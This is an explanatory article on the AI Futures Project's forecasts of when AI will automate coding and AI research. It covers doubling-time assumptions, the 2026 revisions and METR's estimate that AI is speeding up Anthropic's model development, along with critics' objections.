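At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* timelines model with the AI Futures Model. By default, each doubling of the time horizon is still easier than the last. If every doubling were equally hard, an automated coder (AC) would arrive about five years later with Kokotajlo's other inputs and about eleven years later with Lifland's. Even with doublings that get easier in both models, the date for a superhuman coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031, mostly because the new model forecasts less help from AI in research and slower growth in computing power and staff.

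### From a time horizon to an amount of effective compute

The new model measures progress in effective compute instead of months at the 2024 pace, the unit used in the old model. If a company trains an AI system with ten times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of that power twice as useful, effective compute increases twentyfold.

METR plots time horizons against release dates, so the model converts dates into effective compute by simulating how effective compute grows when only people do the research. It then extends the horizon trend along the compute axis until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks an AC needs, which gives the effective compute at which an AC arrives. One of the developers said in an online discussion that the model uses the time horizon only for this estimate. The team wanted to estimate the required compute in other ways too, but ran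 out of time before the launch.

A forecaster sets the amount mainly by choosing the current doubling time, the per-doubling factor and the required 80% horizon. Lifland's medians were a doubling time of 5.5 months, a factor of 0.92, which makes each doubling easier than the last, and a horizon of 125 working years, which the model's website rounds to 130. Kokotajlo also expected doublings to get easier, but he required a horizon of only three years, which he cut to one in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

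In April 2025, Lifland had required a time horizon of ten years for the more demanding superhuman coder. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, thought that even three years was far more than an AI would need to automate most coding. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was overkill for that purpose. It is also unclear what such horizons mean. METR pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do so with no feedback at all, and METR has no tasks that could distinguish between the two.

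With a per-doubling factor of 0.92, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute than the one before. If one doubling takes a tenfold increase, the next takes an 8.3-fold increase and the one after that a sevenfold increase. If the factor were 1, every doubling would take a tenfold increase.

Once the model has the amount of effective compute for an AC, it works out how much coding AI can automate on the way there. It uses an S-shaped curve that has to match the forecaster's estimate of today's coding uplift and reach 100% at the AC. Automating more coding speeds up research, but by much less than the number of AI coders would suggest:

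- People still have to do the remaining coding tasks, which hold up the rest.
- Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns. By default, 100 times as much coding labour is worth about as much as making the coders ten times as fast.
- Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and faster coding doesn't supply it.
- Each further improvement in software efficiency takes more research than the last.

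With Lifland's inputs, AI was making software research only about 1.1 times as fast when the model came out.

A higher per-doubling factor delays the forecast in a second way, through the curve. It raises the effective compute an AC needs, and since the curve still has to start from today's uplift, the curve climbs more slowly. AI therefore gives less help at every point along the way, which slows the growth of effective compute.

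### Why a constant doubling need not take constant time

Lifland estimated that effective compute rose about 10,000-fold in the 29 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is about 45-fold a year. At this rate, a doubling of the horizon that requires a sixfold increase in effective compute takes between five and six months. The same doubling would take about nine months if growth slowed to tenfold a year, and four months if AI assistance raised growth to 200-fold a year. The horizon follows the same exponential in all three cases when plotted against effective compute.

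As in the old model, "exponential" therefore describes how hard the doublings are, not how long they take. The forecasters expect growth in computing power and staff to slow considerably. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, approximates computing power in the AI Futures Model after 2030 as doubling every year at first, with growth falling to 25% a year by 2058.

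The slowdown pushes late dates even later, because a run that still needs several doublings in 2032 has to complete them with slower-growing inputs, while a run that reaches an AC in 2029 avoids most of the slowdown. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, the team gave this as one reason for the forecast's long late tail. In Lifland's simulations, the median date for an AC was late 2030, but there was a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2062.

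One commenter argued that a straight line against calendar time would predict better than one against effective compute until shortly before an AC. The commenter compared this to semiconductors, where progress up to 2010 followed the calendar slightly more closely than it followed cumulative investment. Another cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared 62 technologies and found that progress followed cumulative production slightly more closely than it followed time. Production usually grows exponentially, so the two fit past data about equally well. Their forecasts differ only once inputs stop growing at a steady rate, which happens around 2030 in the AI Futures Model.

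### Constant doublings with Kokotajlo's inputs

In the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo tested how the shape of the growth trend affected his forecast. Switching to a pure exponential, with his other inputs fixed, delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. (He later gave 2035 for what seems to be the same test.) When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the AC arrived in 2030, about a year later than in his original version, where doubling times shrink. Four months is the pace since companies began training models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful outcomes.

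A faster constant pace can therefore offset most of the delay from dropping the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo did not expect the faster pace to last. Other benchmarks had sped up at about the same time, including some on which nobody expects superexponential growth, so he doubted that the horizon had begun superexponential growth towards infinity. He thought companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base and would have to slow down once it took up most of their training compute. His best guess was that the pace would return towards the long-run trend within a year or two. METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that this had not happened eleven months later, so the 2030 result is the more relevant of the two exponential tests.

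Kokotajlo also doubted that the other inputs, especially the required horizon, should stay fixed when the growth shape changes. On the natural reading of "horizon", an AI has a three-year horizon if a company should use it for coding tasks much shorter than three years and hire a person for much longer ones. On that reading, exponential growth in the horizon never produces an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. A forecaster who expects such an AI but prefers an exponential must therefore define the horizon differently, and may need a different threshold for an AC.

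A physicist who commented on the announcement expected the trend to stay exponential and thought that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo called an exponential trend with a lower horizon requirement reasonable, and said the team had built the model so that people could enter assumptions like these.

Two forecasters could disagree about both the shape of growth and what an AC requires, and still give nearly the same date. A rough calculation illustrates this, assuming that the 80% horizon was half an hour at the end of 2025, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and research inputs keep growing at a steady rate. If every doubling takes the same time, the horizon reaches one month of work in October 2029. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before (a factor of 0.92), the horizon reaches three years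 of work in November 2029.

### The reader who got 2042

A reader on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community, also set the per-doubling factor to 1 and got a forecast of 2042 for AC. That is eight years later than Kokotajlo's result from what looks like the same change.

The reader almost certainly started from Lifland's inputs. The AI Futures Project explained in January 2026 that the model's website had loaded them by default until after a round of press articles that month. This is consistent with another test from the website's starting settings, in which raising the factor to 0.99 gave January 2040, so raising it to 1 could easily give 2042. After the articles, the team made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. Anyone who then repeated the reader's test would have got a date closer to 2034.

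The largest known difference between the two sets of inputs is the required horizon. Going from three years to 125 takes another 5.4 doublings, which at 5.5 months each would explain only two and a half years of the eight-year gap. Most of the rest probably arises because the extra doublings fall in the 2030s and early 2040s, when computing power and staff are growing more slowly, and because the higher requirement delays AI's help with research. The forecasters' other inputs also differ, and these tests cannot separate their effect.

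The table compares the published results with the simple formula, which assumes steady growth in research inputs and no extra help from AI. The formula starts from the same half-hour horizon at the end of 2025. It uses Lifland's factor of 0.92 in the first row because Kokotajlo's may have been slightly different. The full model's date in the fourth row is the median of Lifland's simulations, and its other dates come from single runs.

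| Required horizon | Next doubling | Factor | Simple formula | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 0.92 | November 2029 | 2029 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 1 | mid-2030 | 2030 |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 1 | March 2032 | 2034 |
| 125 years | 5.5 months | 0.92 | mid-2030 | late 2030 |
| 125 years | 9.5 months | 0.92 | November 2033 | December 2039 |
| 125 years | 5.5 months | 0.99 | December 2033 | January 2040 |
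| 125 years | 5.5 months | 1 | September 2034 | 2042 |

The simple formula closely matches the full model for dates up to 2030, when AI's help and the slowdown in inputs seem to roughly cancel out. After that, the full model gives increasingly later dates than the formula. One assumption delays Lifland's forecast by about four years at a steady pace, but by about eleven once the slowdown is included.

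The fifth and sixth rows also show that changing the factor from 0.92 to 0.99 has almost the same effect as lengthening the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 9.5. METR's measurements provide some evidence about whether doublings currently take 5.5 months or 9.5, but much weaker evidence about whether each will be 8% or 1% easier than the last.

Raising the required horizon delays the forecast less when each doubling is easier than the last. One of the model's developers raised it to the highest value the website allowed, but this did not delay the AC until 2040. Even reaching July 2038 also required a factor of 0.95. With a factor of 0.92, the simple formula never gives a date later than September 2031, however long the required horizon.

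Later AC dates also lengthen the next stage. Kwa noticed that the time from an AC to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, rose from 2.7 years with a factor of 0.90 to over four years with a factor of 1. This looked odd because the time horizon was supposed to matter only up to the AC. The developer checked by delaying the AC, once with a higher factor and once with a longer doubling time. In both cases, superintelligence followed four years and two months after the AC. A higher factor therefore seems to slow the later stage mainly because that stage starts when computing power is growing more slowly.

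### A model without time horizons

METR reported in January 2026 that changing the per-doubling factor alone could move the forecast date for the AC anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Kwa's note the following month gave nearly the same range, 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo pointed out that the model also accepts factors above 1, so a user can make the date as late as they like.

Kwa considered time horizons too poorly defined to determine such an influential parameter, and built a simpler model that does not use them. It has eight parameters instead of 33. It starts from the share of AI research tasks that AI could automate in January 2026, which Kwa put at 25% to 50%, and assumes that this share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100% as effective compute grows. The model does not assume any superexponential growth, and it treats tasks that AI cannot do as a complete bottleneck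 on the rest.

The median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032. This milestone is broader than an AC because it includes choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding. Kwa found that the date would fall after 2036 only if automation were slow and software improvements also became much harder to find. A forecaster who rejects shrinking doublings therefore doesn't have to accept a date in the 2040s. The 2042 result depends just as much on requiring a 125-year horizon.

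METR published this as a research note, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it. Most of the inputs are educated guesses, so its agreement with the AI Futures Model shows that a simpler structure gives similar dates, but is much weaker evidence that either model is right. Kwa said that checking the simpler model against earlier data was probably not feasible, because AI did little to automate AI research before 2025.

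One commenter suggested a partial check based on coding uplift. The AI Futures Model's median uplift for the start of 2026 is 1.6, which corresponds to automating about 37.5% of the work under Kwa's assumptions. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, the S-shaped curve must be fairly steep, and continuing at that pace would bring the share to 95% around the start of 2030. The commenter took this as evidence against the dates near 2050 that come with a factor of 1. It is a good argument against changing only the factor, but it depends on two estimates of uplift, which nobody had measured well.

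Kokotajlo also wanted to use uplift, and wrote in the announcement that a series of good uplift studies, one every six months, would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons if the data existed. He worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build and test. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were accelerating towards infinity or still growing at a steady pace.

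titotal, to whom the EA Forum reader had addressed the 2042 result, wanted to see the new model validated against data too. In titotal's view, METR's exponential had held up well for nearly a year and the superexponential growth in the *AI 2027* model had not, so the team needed a strong case for trusting its replacement.

### Five years later with the same growth shape

The AI Futures Project compared the two models by setting all of Lifland's inputs to their medians and looking at the date for an SC, since the old model did not forecast an AC. The new model gave December 2031. The old model gave January 2027 with shrinking doublings, and the team used that date because Lifland's median in the new model also has doublings that get easier.

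It split the five years roughly as follows.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before an SC | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

The parameter changes mostly concern the time horizon. New data accounted for 0.6 years of that delay, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly in 2025 than Lifland's old medians predicted. The team noted that this left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at the 50% level.

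Lifland had also raised the factor from 0.90 to 0.92, the doubling time from about 4.7 months to 5.5, and the required horizon from ten years to 125. Applied one after another to the old starting point of 15 minutes in March 2025, these changes add 17 months at a steady pace. About three of those months come from the longer horizon, about seven from the doubling time, and about seven from the factor. Lifland had therefore become slightly less optimistic about how fast doubling times shrink, but this explains at most about half a year of the five years.

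The two years from weaker AI assistance arise because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and assumed too much help from AI systems that were not yet superhuman coders. The interpolation error caused half of that excess help, and the deliberate choice of a more optimistic curve than the new model's caused the other half.

The last two rows are about resources. The team now expected the leading company's computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. It also counted the computing power used in experiments as an input to software progress for the first time. In the old model, only labour limited software research, so AI that supplied more labour sped it up directly. In the new one, limited computing power for experiments can hold back research even when AI makes coding faster.

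Nearly half of the delay in the median forecast came before the team replaced the old model in December. Corrections during 2025 had already moved that model's median for a superhuman coder (SC) from August 2027 to November 2029. The new model's median is about five years later than the original one, around August 2032. The new simulations still gave a 9% chance of an SC by August 2027.

The same changes made the choice between shrinking and constant doublings much more important. In the April 2025 model, switching from shrinking to constant doublings delayed the SC by 20 months. In the new model, the same switch delays Lifland's AC by about eleven years. With constant doublings in both models, the SC date would have moved from September 2028 to 2042 or later, because an SC cannot arrive before the less demanding AC. Runs with constant doublings now take longer because AI does less to shorten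 them and inputs grow more slowly.

### What the press compared

The new model drew news coverage in January 2026, including a Guardian article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several outlets overstated the delay by comparing the old modal year, 2027, with the new model's output at median inputs. The AI Futures Project listed this and other errors in a clarification that month.

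The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also attributed the wrong forecast to Kokotajlo. The website was showing results for Lifland's inputs, as noted in the top left corner. The same default settings therefore probably caused both this mistake and the puzzling 2042 result. With Kokotajlo's own inputs, the model's AC date was 2029.

The Guardian, the business magazine Inc and the Daily Mirror also implied that the team had once been confident in a 2027 date. The team had stressed its uncertainty in the scenario, and added a paragraph about it to the foreword after the coverage. It conceded that its old and new forecasts were tricky to compare correctly because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

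With Lifland's median inputs and shrinking doubling times, the model's SC date moved almost five years later, as much as the coverage suggested. The forecasters' own views changed much less, because they had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for an SC was 2030, three years later than the model's date with median inputs. In December, his overall median for an AC was mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the new model's, to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. His median therefore moved by about two years, but an AC is an easier milestone than an SC, so the change for an SC would be somewhat larger. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

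Some readers took the delay as a reason to distrust the team. Like the press, one reader compared 2027 with 2031 and wrote on the team's blog that such a drastic slowdown had cost the forecasters some credibility.

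## The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier three times in 2026, after a year in which they had mostly moved later. In April the forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time. In August they added two trends that depend less on the shape of growth, and in November they responded to a measurement of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. New views about how quickly doubling times shrink contributed little to these revisions.

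### April: a shorter current doubling time

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They had switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which showed a faster recent trend, and new models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast pace that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder (AC), because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

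| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 5.5 → 4 months | 5.5 → 4.5 months |
| Required horizon | 3 years → 1 year | 125 years, unchanged |
| Median date for an AC | late 2029 → mid-2028 | early 2032 → mid-2030 |

The simple formula can roughly estimate how much each change contributed. If the horizon again starts at half an hour at the end of 2025, and each doubling is 8% shorter than the last, Kokotajlo's old inputs give a date of November 2029. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months moves the date to October 2028, almost 13 months earlier. Lowering the required horizon to one year then moves it another two months earlier. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the change.

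Lifland ran a similar test on the full model, in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. With Kokotajlo's new inputs, the AC arrived in June 2028. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved it to October 2028, and also raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years moved it to December 2029. Lifland's inputs gave November 2029, so these two inputs account for nearly all of the gap between the forecasters. At four months of delay per half-month of doubling time, Kokotajlo's cut from 5.5 months to 4 would bring the AC forward by about a year, close to the formula's answer.

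Going from one year to 125 years takes seven doublings, which would add 31 months if each took 4.5 months. In the model, they added 14 months because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Lifland changed only the doubling time. Under the simple formula, that change brings an automated coder (AC) forward by ten months, but his median moved by about a year and a half. The full model is more sensitive to the doubling time at these later dates because growth in computing power and staff slows. New measurements of current horizons may explain some of the remaining difference.

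Kokotajlo's revisions made his forecast less dependent on whether doubling times shrink or stay constant. Under the simple formula, switching to constant doubling times delays an AC by 28 months with his December inputs and by 16 months with his April inputs. The April delay is smaller because fewer doublings remain and the starting doubling time is shorter.

The two forecasters still disagreed about what an AC has to do. Lifland thought it needed to be more reliable than Kokotajlo did, and they counted time differently for work that many people do in parallel. Kokotajlo also thought an AI might only need to handle tasks long enough to reach a kind of escape velocity, where its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it must do. Lifland wrote that he did not fully understand this argument. Apart from differences in their inputs, he attributed much of the disagreement to intuition.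 Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to an AC in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt that it would take longer.

Some of the evidence in April came from outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies whom the AI Futures Project respected were also still predicting automated research sooner than it did. The team gave their predictions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

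### August: coding uplift and revenue

By August the team wanted to extrapolate something other than time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. The first was that nobody knew what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second was that people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and their answers led to very different dates.

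The team's preferred replacement for the time-horizon trend was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the new version of the model, the forecaster enters how large uplift is today and how fast it is growing, and the model uses these to calculate how much effective compute an AC needs.

The other new trend was the revenue of the leading AI company. Annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an AC and extended the trend to that level. They expected growth to slow from tenfold a year and used five- to sevenfold as their median for the current rate. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, so it measures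 coding ability less directly than the other two trends do.

Each forecaster combined the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and then used their judgement to adjust the result. The table gives the resulting dates for an AC.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
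| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project had not stated this assumption clearly before, and some of its forecasters were already making it.

The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose all the inputs and the same model forecast the growth in effective compute. The team acknowledged that it might have subconsciously favoured its existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift inputs.

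The August version also corrected the model's assumption that AI progress was no faster than it would be with only human researchers. If AI was already speeding up research, each recent doubling of the horizon had required more effective compute than the model estimated. The model combined this underestimate with a future speedup from AI, so its dates came out too early.

### The uplift calculation with Kokotajlo's inputs

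The simplest version of the uplift method projects uplift minus 1 forward, because an uplift of 1 means AI adds no speedup. Kokotajlo's medians for the three inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an AC.

To get from 2 to 20, the added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months from mid-August 2026. The resulting date, May 2028, is the one the team's online calculator gives. The table varies one input at a time. Apart from the first, its dates are rough calculations and not the team's results.

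| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.2 | February 2029 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 4.2 | February 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% longer than the last | 4.2 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed for an AC | 5.0 | September 2028 |
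| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |

Whether each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last matters less here because so few doublings remain. The two assumptions give dates seven months apart. Applied to Kokotajlo's April time-horizon inputs, which require 12 doublings with the first taking four months, they give dates almost five years apart.

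The AI Futures Project still expects uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially. In the full model, growth is nearly exponential until an automated coder (AC) is close, and then the added part of uplift rises sharply as AI automates the last remaining coding tasks. That late acceleration and AI's help with research probably explain why Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation.

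The required uplift is also less contentious. The full model's median uplift for an AC was 32, but the team lowered it to about 20 because the model leaves out the option of using AI on coding tasks it does less efficiently than people. Using 32 would add only four months to the forecast. One reader objected that uplift might be the wrong measure, because AI could make a programmer much faster and still produce nothing without one. The reader wanted evidence that AI can work independently. This is a fair criticism of the simple calculation, which equates an AC with a large enough speedup.

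The current level of uplift is the weakest input because nobody has measured it well. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought the figures too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Going from the lowest of these figures to the highest moves the simple date by two and a half years.

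Anthropic's surveys also provided evidence on the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, so the added speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-run capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. If employees always exaggerate the added speed by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the estimated doubling time. But the first figure was a median among some of Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code users and the second was a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

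### Reality's pace against the *AI 2027* scenario

The team also estimated dates by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in *AI 2027*. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July the figure was about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined.

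The individual results for 2025 varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. Research uplift was well behind the scenario, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research at the start of 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared progress on the 80% time horizon with two *AI 2027* curves. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central run of the April 2025 model adjusted to the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the misdrawn curve that the team had originally published.

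To convert a pace into a date, the team counted 1.75 years from the scenario's start in April 2025 to an AC at the beginning of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 2.33 years, so an AC arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August median one month earlier to account for this method.

Stretching the calendar this way assumes that progress will follow the scenario's accelerating path at a fixed fraction of its speed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this assumption was too optimistic because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for the slowdown, they estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

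### November: METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

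The main published measurement used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

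METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't easily check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help its competitors move faster.

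Five days later, Lifland and colleagues converted these results into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. A simple calculation gives the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which added to 1 is about 1.7. The same calculation with the 1.4 estimate gives a speedup of only about 1.3.

A 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress requires a far greater increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the steps for a doubling of the overall pace:

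- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra used 2 to 3.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only research labour grows, it has to grow by the square of the speedup, which is about four- to ninefold.
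- Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra arrived at about tenfold, with a great deal of uncertainty.

Anthropic employees had informally reported an uplift of about 12, which fits. But the second step depends on how much experiments limit research, which nobody outside the companies knows with any precision.

### From a 1.7-fold speedup to 2027

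In August, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues also calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged real progress to be somewhat behind it.

They focused on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and used several simple extrapolations alongside the full model. None of them extends the time-horizon trend.

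| Method | How it extends the past | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | In a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | At the recent pace | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Research uplift gained per index point | With a growth factor that rises steadily | July or December 2027 |
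| Toy model by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought | With AI progress feeding back into itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR | With the full feedback simulated | February 2027 |

The first method gives a date of July or September 2027 for an SAR, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. It assumes no further speedup from automation, so the faster pace of the past year is enough to produce a date that early.

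The effect of growth shape is clearest in the methods based on uplift. If staff reports are accurate and uplift grows exponentially, an SAR arrives in mid-2028. If the reports are accurate but the growth factor itself rises, the date moves about half a year earlier, to December 2027. (The July date assumes instead that there was no meaningful automation a year earlier and that the whole speedup has come since.) The rising factor works much like titotal's quadexp curve, on which the number of doublings per year increases steadily. Half a year is small compared with the differences growth shape made in the time-horizon models.

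Davidson's model forecasts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. The team inferred from this that an SAR would arrive in 2027.

To get the February date, the forecasters ran the AI Futures Model with its existing inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already matched a median human researcher in research taste by September. That is a higher starting point than in the simple research-taste method, and the model then adds acceleration from automation. Few runs pass the filter, so the result depends on extreme combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speedup in those runs was growing more slowly than in the typical run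 selected on the November condition alone.

Lifland and colleagues examined their model's inputs and structure to find out why it had not predicted the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their top candidate explanations concerned coding shortly before the AC milestone. Davidson was also unsure whether the cause was a larger coding uplift than expected, better performance at research itself, or something else. Lifland's team published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

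Every author thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish, had given even odds of an SAR arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

### Objections to the 2027 dates

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR had ruled out training compute, but not compute for experiments, as a main cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual compute for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with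 no extra help from AI.

That could noticeably lower the AI-driven speedup. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else. If experimental computing power and AI's help mattered equally, as Tadepalli expects, each would contribute a factor of about 1.4. But the straight-line extension of research taste would be affected less than the filtered model, because it depends on how fast AI has been improving, not why.

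Tadepalli also doubted the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98% follows from the usual assumption that extra researchers have diminishing returns, so one researcher working seven times as fast is worth about 49 at normal speed. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

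This is the strongest objection to the self-reports, though the two surveys measured different things. OpenAI's question compared new models with GPT-5.2, so it left out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. OpenAI may also be getting less out of its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expected the true uplift to be only a little higher than the survey implied.

Another objection applies only to TED-AI. An AI that outperforms every human AI researcher might still lack the data to master other fields, which METR's assessment does not address, so someone who accepts an SAR in 2027 could still expect TED-AI much later. Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind, which had caught up in public benchmarks although many people, including Tadepalli, had expected its weaker internal models to leave it behind.

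Davidson accepted more of the evidence in *Updates from METR report* (2026), finding a clear case for earlier automation of AI research but only a moderately stronger case than before for runaway progress afterwards. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps. That speedup does not test the milder view that computing power will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson was less bullish than the AI Futures Project and thought an intelligence explosion was far from inevitable.

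The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the team had gone somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He noted that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically. He also asked why so many people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

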